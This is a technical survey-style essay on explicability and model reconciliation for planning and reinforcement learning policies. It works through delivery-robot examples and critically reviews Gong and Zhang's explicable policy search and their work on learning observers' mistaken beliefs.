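# Explicability and model-based explanation for reinforcement learning policies

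## Policies, models and observers

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and settles on a rule for choosing actions, called its policy. The agent's behaviour is explicable when it is roughly what an observer who knows the agent's goal expects. When the agent does something else, a model-based explanation tells the observer which of their beliefs about the task made the behaviour look wrong. Both ideas come from automated planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions from a written description of the task. They are harder to apply to reinforcement learning because a learned policy often comes with no such description.

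*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot told to darken a bright room. The robot can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has difficulty moving, breaking the bulbs may be the easiest option. A person in the room who doesn't know that the robot has trouble moving can't make sense of the broken glass. The robot's choice is correct under its own description of the task, but that description differs from the person's understanding of it.

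### The decision problem

Most work on reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the immediate reward for that action. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The definition usually also includes a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

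A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to collect rewards sooner. When a task has a fixed end, γ can be 1. The aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

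For example, a delivery robot might receive a reward of 20 when it arrives and −1 for every step. It can take a ramp, which is 4 steps, or a corridor, which is 7. Without discounting, the return is 20 − 4 = 16 for the ramp and 20 − 7 = 13 for the corridor, so the best policy takes the ramp.

The probability of a trajectory from a given start state is the product of π(a | s) for each action the agent takes and p(s′ | s, a) for each resulting transition. The policy is π, while p is a property of the environment, and an agent can learn a good policy without estimating p.

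### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, "model" means the transition and reward functions, or an estimate of them. Anyone who has the model can compute the best policy without moving the robot, by working backwards from the goal. The robot's position is worth 19 one step from the door, 18 two steps away, and so on down to 16 at the foot of the ramp. Usually nobody has the model in advance. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes two approaches for that case. Model-free methods "learn a controller without learning a model", where a controller is a policy, while model-based methods learn the model first and derive the policy from it.

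Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the best estimate at the state reached. Suppose the estimate for stepping onto the ramp is 10. The robot takes the step, receives a reward of −1, and lands in a state whose best estimate is 17. The target is therefore −1 + 17 = 16, and with a learning rate of one half the estimate rises from 10 to 13. Q-learning does not record how likely the step was to lead to that state.

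When there are too many states for a table of estimates, a neural network replaces the table. A deep policy network receives the features of a state, such as camera pixels or a position on a map, and outputs a probability for each action. It stores its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. None of these weights is a transition probability, and the network does not store the reward function, which was used only to adjust the weights. A network trained by Q-learning holds slightly more information, since it outputs a predicted return for each action, but a prediction of 16 for the ramp cannot be separated into 20 for arriving minus 4 for the steps. Model-based agents do hold estimates of the transition and reward functions. Those estimates are often neural networks as well, so a model in the technical sense may not be readable by a person.

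It would be too quick to conclude that a policy on its own never amounts to a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable policy fixes a model of its environment even if nobody trained it to have one. Their agent receives a goal along with the state, and a goal can be a chain of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such chains. Suppose that on every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then someone who can query the policy freely can recover any transition probability p with an error of at most

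√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

One method estimates an environment's transition probabilities by giving an agent either-or goals and recording which branch it pursues, since a competent agent tends to pursue the likelier one. If the agent does half as well as the best agent on chains of up to 101 sub-goals, the method's error bound for a transition probability of 0.5 is 0.1. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed some goals completely.

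The theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the whole state of a finite environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to randomised agents and to partial views of the state, though the estimate is less accurate when the agent randomises. The original theorem does not cover a policy that has learned a single errand, like the delivery robot's, because it takes no goal as input. Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy which is optimal only for immediate outcomes contains no information about the transition probabilities. They claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

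### Symbolic models

In planning, a person typically writes the model down first. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard notation called STRIPS. A state is the set of named facts that are true, and any fact outside the set is false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. If all of an action's preconditions are in state s, the action can run, and the new state is

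(s \ deletes) ∪ adds,

that is, s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Each action has a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal facts hold, and an optimal plan is one that no other plan undercuts.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give an example for the Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Here are two of its actions, in plainer notation than theirs:

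```
move (from, to)
  preconditions:  robot at from, hand tucked, crouched
  adds:           robot at to
  deletes:        robot at from

tuck
  preconditions:  none
  adds:           hand tucked, crouched
  deletes:        none
```

The planner finds a four-step plan for the robot to carry a block to another place: pick up, tuck, move, put down. The tuck step is necessary because the robot can move only when "hand tucked" and "crouched" are true, and neither is true just after it picks up the block.

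The transition function of a Markov decision process plays the same role as these lines, giving a probability for each combination of state, action and successor state. The symbolic form is convenient for explanation because it consists of separate statements, such as "move has the precondition hand tucked", that a person can accept or reject individually.

### Explicability as distance from the expected plan

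Explicability brings in a second model, the one that the observer believes the agent has. Zhang and colleagues ask for the agent's plan π that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′)

Here π′ is the plan the observer expects, dist measures the distance between the two plans, and the weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to meet the observer's expectations. When α is zero, those expectations have no effect and the robot may break the bulbs. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the observer may expect any of several plans, and a plan is less explicable the farther it is from the nearest of them.

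The agent's own model is needed even when the observer's is known, because the observer may expect something the agent cannot do, or can do only very inefficiently. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses the observer model only to guide the search for a plan.

Kulkarni and colleagues use three measures of the distance between the agent's plan and the plan the observer expects. The crudest compares the sets of actions in the two plans, and equals one minus the share they have in common. The Fetch's plan has four actions, and an observer who has never heard of tucking expects only three of them, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. This measure ignores order, so a car that changes lanes and only then switches on its indicator is at distance zero from one that signals first. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore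 also compare the sequences of states, which differ between the two cars, and the causal links, which are the facts that one action brings about and a later one relies on. They fitted a regression to predict people's judgements of which actions made sense from the three distances.

Researchers cannot inspect an observer's mental model directly. Zhang and colleagues had people label each action in a plan with the task it seemed to serve, rather than writing the model down. For a rover, the tasks might be collecting, storing or observing. They treated an action with no label as inexplicable. In their example, the rover drives to a neighbouring square and straight back, and the second move fits no task. A plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions that have a label, and a statistical model trained on the labels predicts that fraction for new plans.

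Kulkarni and colleagues built an explicit observer model for a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers judged plans action by action and answered eight questions about how such a car ought to behave, such as whether it should signal before changing lanes. The observer model used the majority answers and left out two questions on which the drivers were split. On each of 13 new problems, ten people rated the explicable plan above the lowest-cost plan, and in seven of the 13 the explicable plan had a higher cost. The definition therefore matches something that people recognise. But because the observer model combines the majority's answers, a driver who was in the minority on several questions might still find the car's "explicable" driving odd.

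### Model reconciliation

The other remedy, which Chakraborti and colleagues call model reconciliation, keeps the plan and changes what the observer believes. They begin with a plan that is optimal in the agent model but not in the observer model. A correction adds one statement to the observer model or removes one, bringing it closer to the agent model. An explanation is a set of corrections, and it is complete if the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected observer model. They look for the smallest complete explanation.

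In the Fetch example the observer sees no reason to tuck, and the tuck looks like a wasted step. The correction takes one change:

- Observer model: move needs the robot to be at its starting place.
- Agent model: move needs that, and also "hand tucked" and "crouched".
- Correction: add "hand tucked" to the preconditions of move.

Every plan that leaves out the tuck now fails in the observer's model too, so the robot's four-step plan becomes optimal there. The explanation deliberately leaves the observer wrong about crouching, because a short explanation is easier to take in. But Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if the observer later learns that moving requires a crouch, without learning that tucking also lowers the torso, they will expect a separate crouch action and the plan will look faulty again. A longer explanation, of two statements, remains valid whatever further true corrections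 the observer receives.

The algorithm searches for the smallest set of corrections by starting from the observer model and trying corrections one at a time, then in combination, checking after each attempt whether the agent's plan has become optimal. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, two or three corrections were enough, but logistics problems with five differences needed four or all five. The search can also be slow. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The experiments created the observer models by randomly deleting parts of the agent model, and measured only the size of the correction sets and the search time. They had no human participants, so they do not show whether hearing the smallest set of corrections helps a person understand the plan better.

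Chakraborti and colleagues make some strong assumptions. They take the observer model as known and written in the same language as the agent's, and they assume that the observer can find optimal plans as well as the planner can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects the assumption of a known observer model for assistive robots, because users would have to spell out everything they believe about the robot. The smallest set of corrections may also not be unique. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. For both reasons, counting statements does not settle which explanation to give.

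The choice between the two remedies depends partly on whether it is better to make the agent somewhat less efficient through explicable behaviour or to take up the observer's attention with an explanation. Kulkarni and colleagues think a person in the middle of a critical mission may not have attention to spare. Where communication is impossible, changing the agent's behaviour may be the only remedy.

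### The delivery robot and its observer

The delivery robot also has an observer. The ramp is safe, but the observer believes that the robot slips there half the time and that each slip carries a penalty of 10 without stopping the delivery. Under these beliefs, the ramp is worth 16 − ½ × 10 = 11.

| | Ramp | Corridor | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent model | 16 | 13 | ramp |
| Observer model | 11 | 13 | corridor |

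The two models have the same reward for arriving, penalty for each step and route lengths. They differ only in the chance of a slip, which is enough for the observer to expect the robot to take the corridor and be puzzled, perhaps worried, when it heads for the ramp.

Explicability compares the behaviour that two explicit models recommend, the agent's and the observer's, and model reconciliation edits the observer's model until the agent's plan makes sense in it. A learned policy may supply neither model. A robot that found its route by trial and error may have a network that sends it up a ramp but contains no statement that the ramp is safe. An observer may worry that the robot will slip but has never put a probability on it. Researchers can try to learn the observer's model from people, as Gong and Zhang do in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022). But an explanation must also be true of the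 agent, and without an agent model it is unclear what would make it true or how anyone would check. The problem is to find out how much of explicability and model reconciliation still applies without explicit models, and what researchers can still claim when they explain a learned policy.

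## Explicable policies: learning what an observer expects

Gong and Zhang's *Explicable Policy Search* extends explicability from planning to reinforcement learning without requiring anyone to write down either model. The agent learns by trial and error, and the observer compares pairs of short pieces of behaviour, choosing the more expected one in each pair. These choices supply a second reward function, the expectation reward, which the agent trains on together with the task reward.

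The motivating example is a drone that normally flies almost straight to its destination. Heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about may make this route impossible. The drone could then follow a smooth curve, which is efficient because it has few sharp turns, or a zigzag that stays closer to the straight line. The zigzag is less efficient but probably looks more normal to the observer. The drone therefore has to find a route that is neither its own best one nor the one the observer expects.

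### Comparing two distributions of trajectories

In planning, the observer expects one plan or a few, and explicability is a distance between plans. A learned policy and its environment may both be random, so the same policy can produce many trajectories. Gong and Zhang therefore compare two probability distributions over trajectories. The first, p(τ), is the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ in the real environment, and the second, q(τ), is the probability that the observer gives to τ. The observer's distribution combines the transition function they believe in with the policy they would expect under it. Gong and Zhang assume that the observer is "noisily rational", giving better behaviour more probability but not giving all of it to the best.

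They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(τ) · log( p(τ) / q(τ) ), summed over all trajectories τ

Each logarithm compares a trajectory's probability under the agent's policy with the probability the observer assigns to it, as a ratio of the first to the second. The sum averages these logarithms over the agent's own runs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the agent can produce a trajectory that the observer considers impossible.

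The explicability score of a policy is −D(p ‖ q), so its highest possible value is zero. Explicable policy search looks for the policy that maximises

expected return − λ · D(p ‖ q)

where λ sets how much return the agent will give up to match the observer's expectations.

Gong and Zhang first considered a simpler score, the average probability that the observer assigns to the agent's trajectories. They rejected it because it ignores how often the agent produces each trajectory. In their view, if the observer expects a behavior in one run out of ten, the policy becomes less explicable when the agent does it more or less often than that.

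### The delivery robot's best policy

In the delivery robot example from the previous section, the observer's model gives the ramp a value of 11 and the corridor a value of 13. Suppose the observer models the robot as noisily rational, choosing each route with probability proportional to exp(value), which is a softmax at temperature 1. The corridor then has probability e¹³ / (e¹³ + e¹¹) = 0.881 and the ramp has probability 0.119. The observer thinks the robot slips on the ramp half the time, so a ramp run without a slip has probability 0.060 in the observer's model. In reality the robot never slips, so it has two possible trajectories, a clean ramp run with a return of 16 and a corridor run with a return of 13.

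Problems of this kind have a known solution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives it and traces it back to work in control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s: the best distribution is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and rescaled so that it sums to one. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories. Here the reference distribution is the observer's, so

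P(ramp) / P(corridor) = (0.060 / 0.881) · exp(3/λ)

where 3 is the difference between the two returns. The formula applies because the robot can choose freely between its two trajectories. In an environment that is really random, the agent chooses actions and cannot choose their outcomes, so the best policy generally has to be found by other means.

| λ | Runs by the ramp | Expected return | Explicability score |
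|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.0 | −2.82 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 15.9 | −2.57 |
| 1 | 58% | 14.7 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 23% | 13.7 | −0.21 |
| very large | 6% | 13.2 | −0.06 |

Even a robot that ignored its return would not reach a score of zero, because the observer expects some slips and the robot cannot produce them. If the observer were certain that the robot would slip, they would assign probability zero to a clean ramp run, and the divergence of any policy that used the ramp would be infinite. The robot would then avoid the ramp for every λ above zero.

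### Randomised routes

At λ = 1 the best policy takes the ramp on 58% of runs and the corridor on the rest. Its objective value is 13.7, compared with 13.2 for always taking the ramp and 12.9 for always taking the corridor. Calling this behaviour "expected" is odd, because an observer watches one run at a time and on most runs sees the robot climb a ramp that they thought it had a 12% chance of choosing.

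The observer's 88% could mean that they expect the robot to vary its route and take the corridor seven times out of eight. It could also mean that they expect the robot to take the same route every day and are 88% sure that it is the corridor. In the second case, a robot that switches between routes matches neither possibility they had in mind. The distribution q(τ) combines randomness in the robot's behavior with the observer's uncertainty about that behavior, so minimizing the KL divergence pushes the robot to randomize in both cases.

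A score based on the average log-probability of the agent's behaviour avoids this. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses such a score to judge how human the choices of language-model agents look, and expresses it as minus the sum of the agent's entropy (how random its choices are) and its KL divergence from the human model. Unlike the KL score, the log-probability score therefore penalises randomness. If the delivery robot maximised its return plus λ times the log-probability score, it would never randomise. It would always take the ramp for λ below about 1.11 and the corridor above that.

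*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to doubt that switching routes is explicable. In this account, behaviour is explicable if the observer can attribute it to some model of the agent that they already have in mind, rather than to a "random agent" that might do anything. The formula covers a single episode, but over many deliveries, a robot that changes its route for no visible reason would tend to make the random agent look more plausible. For a robot that the same people see every day, consistently taking the corridor seems closer to what "expected" ordinarily means than matching their percentages.

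### Deriving the expectation reward

The delivery example took the observer's distribution as known. To learn it, Gong and Zhang write out the two trajectory probabilities. The agent's is the product of π(a | s) and p(s′ | s, a) over all steps, as before. In the observer's, q(a | s), the policy they expect, and q(s′ | s, a), the transitions they believe in, take their place. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the starting state cancels because both models share it:

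−D(p ‖ q) = average over the agent's runs of Σ [ log q(a | s) + log q(s′ | s, a) − log π(a | s) − log p(s′ | s, a) ]

The terms −log π(a | s) average to the entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The terms −log p(s′ | s, a) average to what Gong and Zhang call the environment entropy, which is high where the next state is hard to foresee. The agent can estimate both from its own experience. Everything it doesn't know about the observer is in the other two terms, and the expectation reward u is their sum:

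u(s, a) = log q(a | s) + log q(s′ | s, a)

At each step, the agent then maximises the task reward plus λ times the sum of u, the environment entropy and the policy entropy. Gong and Zhang also discount u and the entropies, although the divergence is undiscounted, so the result approximates the original objective.

An observer might expect the robot to take the corridor because they think the ramp is slippery, or because they would rather not have robots on the ramp. Learning the observer's beliefs and reward separately is possible, but Gong and Zhang consider it impractical for real tasks. Learning a single expectation reward that combines the two saves a lot of work, because there is no need to determine which one is responsible.

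To learn u, the method shows people pairs of trajectory segments, σ₁ and σ₂, and models their answers with a softmax:

P(σ₁ is more expected) = exp(U₁) / ( exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) )

Here U₁ and U₂ are the sums of u along the two segments. For the delivery robot, u should add up to log 0.881 = −0.13 along the corridor and log 0.060 = −2.82 along the clean ramp run. The formula then gives a 94% probability that the observer will pick the corridor as more expected. Training adjusts u to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer.

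In the supplement to *Explicable Policy Search*, the training loop runs as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy and stores the transitions it experiences.
2. A neural network learns to predict the mean and spread of the next state from those transitions. The environment entropy comes from this network.
3. The program picks pairs of segments from the stored runs, and a person chooses the more expected one in each pair.
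4. A second network learns u from the answers. Each time u changes, the program recalculates the rewards of the stored transitions.
5. The agent updates its policy on the combined reward with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard model-free algorithm that already includes a bonus for policy entropy.

The agent learns a transition model, but the method uses it only to calculate an entropy and never shows it to the observer.

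### Problems with the derivation

Gong and Zhang state as a proposition that a unique u reproduces the observer's distribution, but the next state s′ appears only on the right-hand side of their formula for u. Suppose the observer thinks the robot slips on the ramp 30% of the time, and it does sometimes slip. Then u for "step onto the ramp" would have to include log 0.7 when the robot stays upright and log 0.3 when it slips, which a single number can't do. Rewards at later steps can make up part of the difference, since a slip leads to a different state, but they can't do so in general, because the same state may be likely after one action and unlikely after another.

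The proposition is safe when the real environment is deterministic. The people answering questions see only behaviour that the agent has produced, and in a deterministic environment the state and action fix the next state, so the delivery robot causes no trouble. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) find the same limit in a related method, which infers a person's reward function from demonstrations and also makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards. They show that this form is correct for deterministic transitions but can go badly wrong for random ones. In their example, a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The formula treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can obtain as often as it likes for a small fixed penalty, so it may predict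 that the agent will take the shortcut.

A straightforward fix is to let the reward depend on the next state. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) do this in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* for a related problem, where an agent trains in a simulator whose transitions differ from the real world's. They minimise the same kind of divergence between trajectory distributions, and their correction to the reward is a function of the state, the action and the next state. They estimate it with two classifiers that predict whether a transition came from the simulator or the real world.

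A second problem concerns the environment entropy, for which the agent gets a bonus. Gong and Zhang conclude that an explicable agent prefers the more random parts of the environment, because its actions matter less there and its trajectories are more likely to match the observer's expectations even if the policies differ. But if u is exact, there is no such preference. Suppose that from some patch of ground the agent ends up in one of eight squares with equal probability. The environment entropy is log 8, or about 2.08. An observer with correct beliefs gives each square a probability of 1/8, which contributes about −2.08 to u and cancels the bonus. In general, the environment entropy and the observer's log q(s′ | s, a) together average to minus the KL divergence between the real and the believed transitions, which is never positive and is zero wherever the observer is right. Eysenbach and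 colleagues note that their own correction is also zero where the two sets of transitions it compares agree.

Randomness in the environment also does not hide a difference between the policies. Gong and Zhang assume that the observer sees the agent's actions as well as its states, so an unexpected action counts in full wherever it happens. A pull towards randomness is a known defect in inverse reinforcement learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes how later methods remove the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment and count only the randomness in the agent's own choices. In explicable policy search, the bonus cancels only to the extent that u is accurate. If the learned u is inaccurate, the agent may be drawn to unpredictable places that no observer expects it to visit. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

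The learned u is also only loosely tied to the scale that the derivation requires. If the two segments in a question have the same length, adding a constant to u at every step changes none of the predicted answers, but it does change the policy when routes differ in length. The corridor is three steps longer than the ramp, so adding −0.9 per step would cancel the observer's preference for the corridor. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique u would require optimising it over all pairs of trajectories. They instead normalise the learned rewards and, according to the supplement, clip them to a fixed range.

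The softmax has a similar problem. It estimates the gap between two segments from how consistently people choose one over the other, so if everyone always picked the corridor, the model would rate the ramp as extremely unlikely. But a person could always pick the corridor while thinking the ramp only slightly less likely.

### Four navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated tasks in which an agent crosses a 7 × 7 area, with a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 100 for falling into a pit. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and every move includes some random noise. A program simulated the observers, generating their answers from a model with false beliefs about the environment. In the first two tasks, the observer thinks the agent's movements are noisier near the pit, which would make passing it risky, but the noise is the same everywhere. In the third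 and fourth, the agent can take an icy path or a sandy one, and the observer thinks it slips on ice and copes well with sand. In fact, it moves well on ice, but it gets stuck on sand in the third task and is merely slower there in the fourth.

They compared explicable policy search with three other methods:

- Soft Actor-Critic maximises the task reward and ignores the observer.
- Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences uses only the observer's answers and ignores the task reward.
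- Policy shaping trains one policy on each source and multiplies their probabilities.

The numbers below are average returns over 100 runs. Each number in brackets is the return minus the published explicability score.

| Task | Explicable policy search | Task reward only | Answers only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pit | 95.5 (0.66) | 97.5 (4.89) | 74.5 (1.50) | 93.9 (4.74) |
| 2. Pit, two ways round | 94.1 (1.97) | 95.7 (4.65) | 23.3 (2.34) | 95.6 (4.89) |
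| 3. Ice, impassable sand | 96.8 (2.08) | 94.5 (2.59) | −50.8 (0.03) | −178.8 (2.70) |
| 4. Ice, slow sand | 92.4 (0.20) | 93.3 (2.50) | 26.5 (0.03) | 90.1 (0.00) |

The explicable agent behaves sensibly. In the first two tasks it takes a detour around the pit, while the agent trained only on the task reward goes straight past it. In the third it takes the ice, although the observer does not expect it to, because the sand would greatly reduce its return. In the fourth, where sand is only a nuisance, it does what the observer expects.

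Policy shaping fails on the third task because multiplying conflicting policies loses the information in both. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the normalized product gives each action 0.5. Adding rewards avoids this because a large loss on the task can outweigh a mild expectation. Gong and Zhang also ran the method with an observer who had no false beliefs, and the agent behaved as it would under Soft Actor-Critic, as expected.

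Gong and Zhang say they computed the published explicability scores from the negative KL divergence, which cannot exceed zero, but the scores for their own method are all above 92. The supplement does not explain this discrepancy. Every score equals the return or is at most 4.89 below it, so the scores are probably the return minus the divergence, perhaps with a weight on the divergence. If so, the figures in brackets are the divergences, and a smaller one means a more explicable policy.

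On that reading, explicable policy search is more explicable than Soft Actor-Critic in all four tasks, but it is not the most explicable method in all four, although Gong and Zhang report that it is. In the third task, the agent trained only on the observer's answers has a divergence of 0.03, against 2.08 for explicable policy search. In the fourth, both that agent and policy shaping come closer to the observer's expectations than explicable policy search does. This fits the method's purpose, which is to compromise between the task and the observer. The same reading also explains why Soft Actor-Critic seemed to score so well on explicability, because most of its score was its return.

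The experiment has two other limitations. The simulated observers answered according to the kind of model the method assumes, so the experiment could not test whether people answer that way. Gong and Zhang also tuned λ by hand for each task, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences in behaviour.

### Driving on sleet

In the study with human participants, a simulated car follows another car on a motorway, and the car in front suddenly slows down. On a sleety day, braking works poorly and the best response is to change lanes. Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online to train the system, one of whom failed an attention check. The participants first rated the importance of four aspects of driving on a five-point scale, and these ratings became the weights of the task reward. Distance to the car in front was rated highest, at 4.57. After watching the car brake in normal conditions,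 12 of the 14 participants expected it to slow down effectively on a sleety day.

Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind. The result shows that people can be wrong about a vehicle's abilities, but the participants had just watched a demonstration of effective braking, which may have produced some of the expectation the study measured.

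A new group rated the behaviour of three trained cars from 1 to 10, and 11 of them gave valid responses.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average rating | Standard deviation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Task reward only | changes lane at once | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| Answers only | brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

The car trained only on people's answers came dangerously close to the car in front. The explicable car lost some return by braking first, and people liked it best. The difference among the three was significant (analysis of variance, p = 0.037).

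That test assumes 33 independent ratings, but 11 people each rated all three cars, and someone who rates one car highly may rate the others highly too. A repeated-measures test would have been the right one, and it could have made the evidence look stronger or weaker. The analysis also doesn't show which cars differ. A simple two-sample calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives p of about 0.02 for the explicable car against the car trained on the task reward, and about 0.10 against the car trained only on people's answers. The evidence is therefore less certain for the comparison that matters most for the method, which is whether adding the task reward to people's expectations improves on expectations alone.

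A more serious problem is that the raters judged how good the behaviour was rather than how expected it was, and Gong and Zhang describe the winning car as the "most preferable". People may prefer a car that brakes and then swerves to safety because it avoids a crash, whether or not they expected it to. Sreedharan and colleagues measured expectation more directly by asking people to rate a robot's route from "Completely Expected" to "Completely Surprising". They used a paired test when the same people rated two routes.

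The same ambiguity affects the training data. In the main paper, participants choose the segment that better matches their expectations, but in the supplement they choose their "preferred" behaviour. If they chose what they liked, the learned function is an ordinary preference reward and the experiment tests a combination of two rewards. The two accounts also differ on whether an algorithm or the researchers picked the questions, and on whether sleet made the car's movements random. If the movements were deterministic, as the supplement states, the missing next state is not a problem in this study, but it remains one in the navigation tasks, where every move is noisy.

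### Later work

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), from the same laboratory, present the direct successor in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*. They point out that the original method needs trial and error to find a good λ. Their version drops the entropy terms, adds a limit on safety risk, and starts from a known expectation reward instead of asking people. They use the original method as a baseline, so their experiments retest the policy search but not the step from people's answers to the expectation reward. No independent group appears to have repeated the driving study, which had only 11 raters and remains the main evidence that the full method works with real people.

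## When the observer's expectations are mistaken

Explicable policy search trains an agent to match what people expect, even when they are wrong, as they were about braking on sleet. A person's feedback can reflect what they want the agent to do, what they expect it to do, or a mixture of the two. Neither has to be optimal, meaning the behaviour that earns the highest task return in the real environment. Any two of the three can differ:

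- Expected and wanted: an observer who believes the delivery robot's ramp is slippery expects the robot to slip on half its climbs, but doesn't want it to.
- Expected and optimal: Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that can get stuck on hardwood. A user who doesn't know this expects it to clean the living room, but its best policy is to stay out.
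- Wanted and optimal: Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to the art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. If the metro is quickest, it is optimal for the stated goal, but the tourist may have wanted to cross the river and see the city centre. They didn't say so because they thought every route went that way.

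### How a false belief becomes a false preference

Reward learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's judgements. This requires an assumption about what the person thinks each action leads to, usually that they know the true transition probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot's observer wants exactly what the task reward describes, and compares the two routes using the values they believe, 13 for the corridor and 11 for the ramp. Their answers then favour the corridor by 2. A learner whose model correctly treats the ramp as safe values it at 16, so it can fit these answers only by adding a penalty of 5 for using the ramp. That 5 is the expected cost of the slips the observer imagines (½ × 10), but the learner treats it as a dislike of ramps. If the building later fitted a non-slip surface that the observer trusted, they would be happy to see the robot on the ramp, but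 the learned penalty would still discourage the robot from using it.

The error can also reverse a preference. Gong and Zhang simulated a person rating a robot on a 7 × 7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated person wrongly believed that the "up" command moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. If the reward is above the robot, this person rates "down" highly. A learning algorithm that uses the commands' true effects infers that the person prefers the squares below. Two methods that assumed the person understood the commands converged on rewards that favored the wrong direction.

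A person's false belief distorts the inferred reward more when it changes the person's behavior more. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often an agent moves in an unintended direction, and inferred rewards from their demonstrations. The error in the reward followed the difference between the policy the learner assumed and the person's actual policy more closely than it followed the size of the false belief. An observer who thought the ramp caused a slip one time in a hundred would still choose the ramp, so the learner would infer almost the right reward.

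### Learning beliefs and rewards together

Gong and Zhang's remedy is to treat the person's beliefs as unknown too, and to infer them along with the reward. Their method takes ratings of the robot's runs and repeats four steps:

1. It draws candidate reward weights and candidate transition beliefs from its current probability distributions over both.
2. For each pair of candidates, it computes the policy that a person with that reward and those beliefs would expect.
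3. It predicts the person's ratings. A predicted rating is the top rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that the expected policy gives to the robot's actions. On a five-point scale, a run of two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 5 × √0.36 = 3.
4. It shifts both distributions towards the candidates that predicted the real ratings well, while keeping them close to its prior assumptions.

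When the up and down commands were reversed, the learned reward was at a distance of 12.2 from the true reward, compared with 26.7 for the same method without belief learning.

Gong and Zhang also tested the method on people, with a simulated robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can use an umbrella to stay dry, but then it may spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and 12 people in each group gave valid answers. Gong and Zhang had set the spilling probabilities so that the humanoid spilled less, but before watching, people thought it more likely to spill than the wheeled robot (3.58 against 2.92 out of 5). People also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings alone, the method recovered both differences, while the version without belief learning inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot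 dry.

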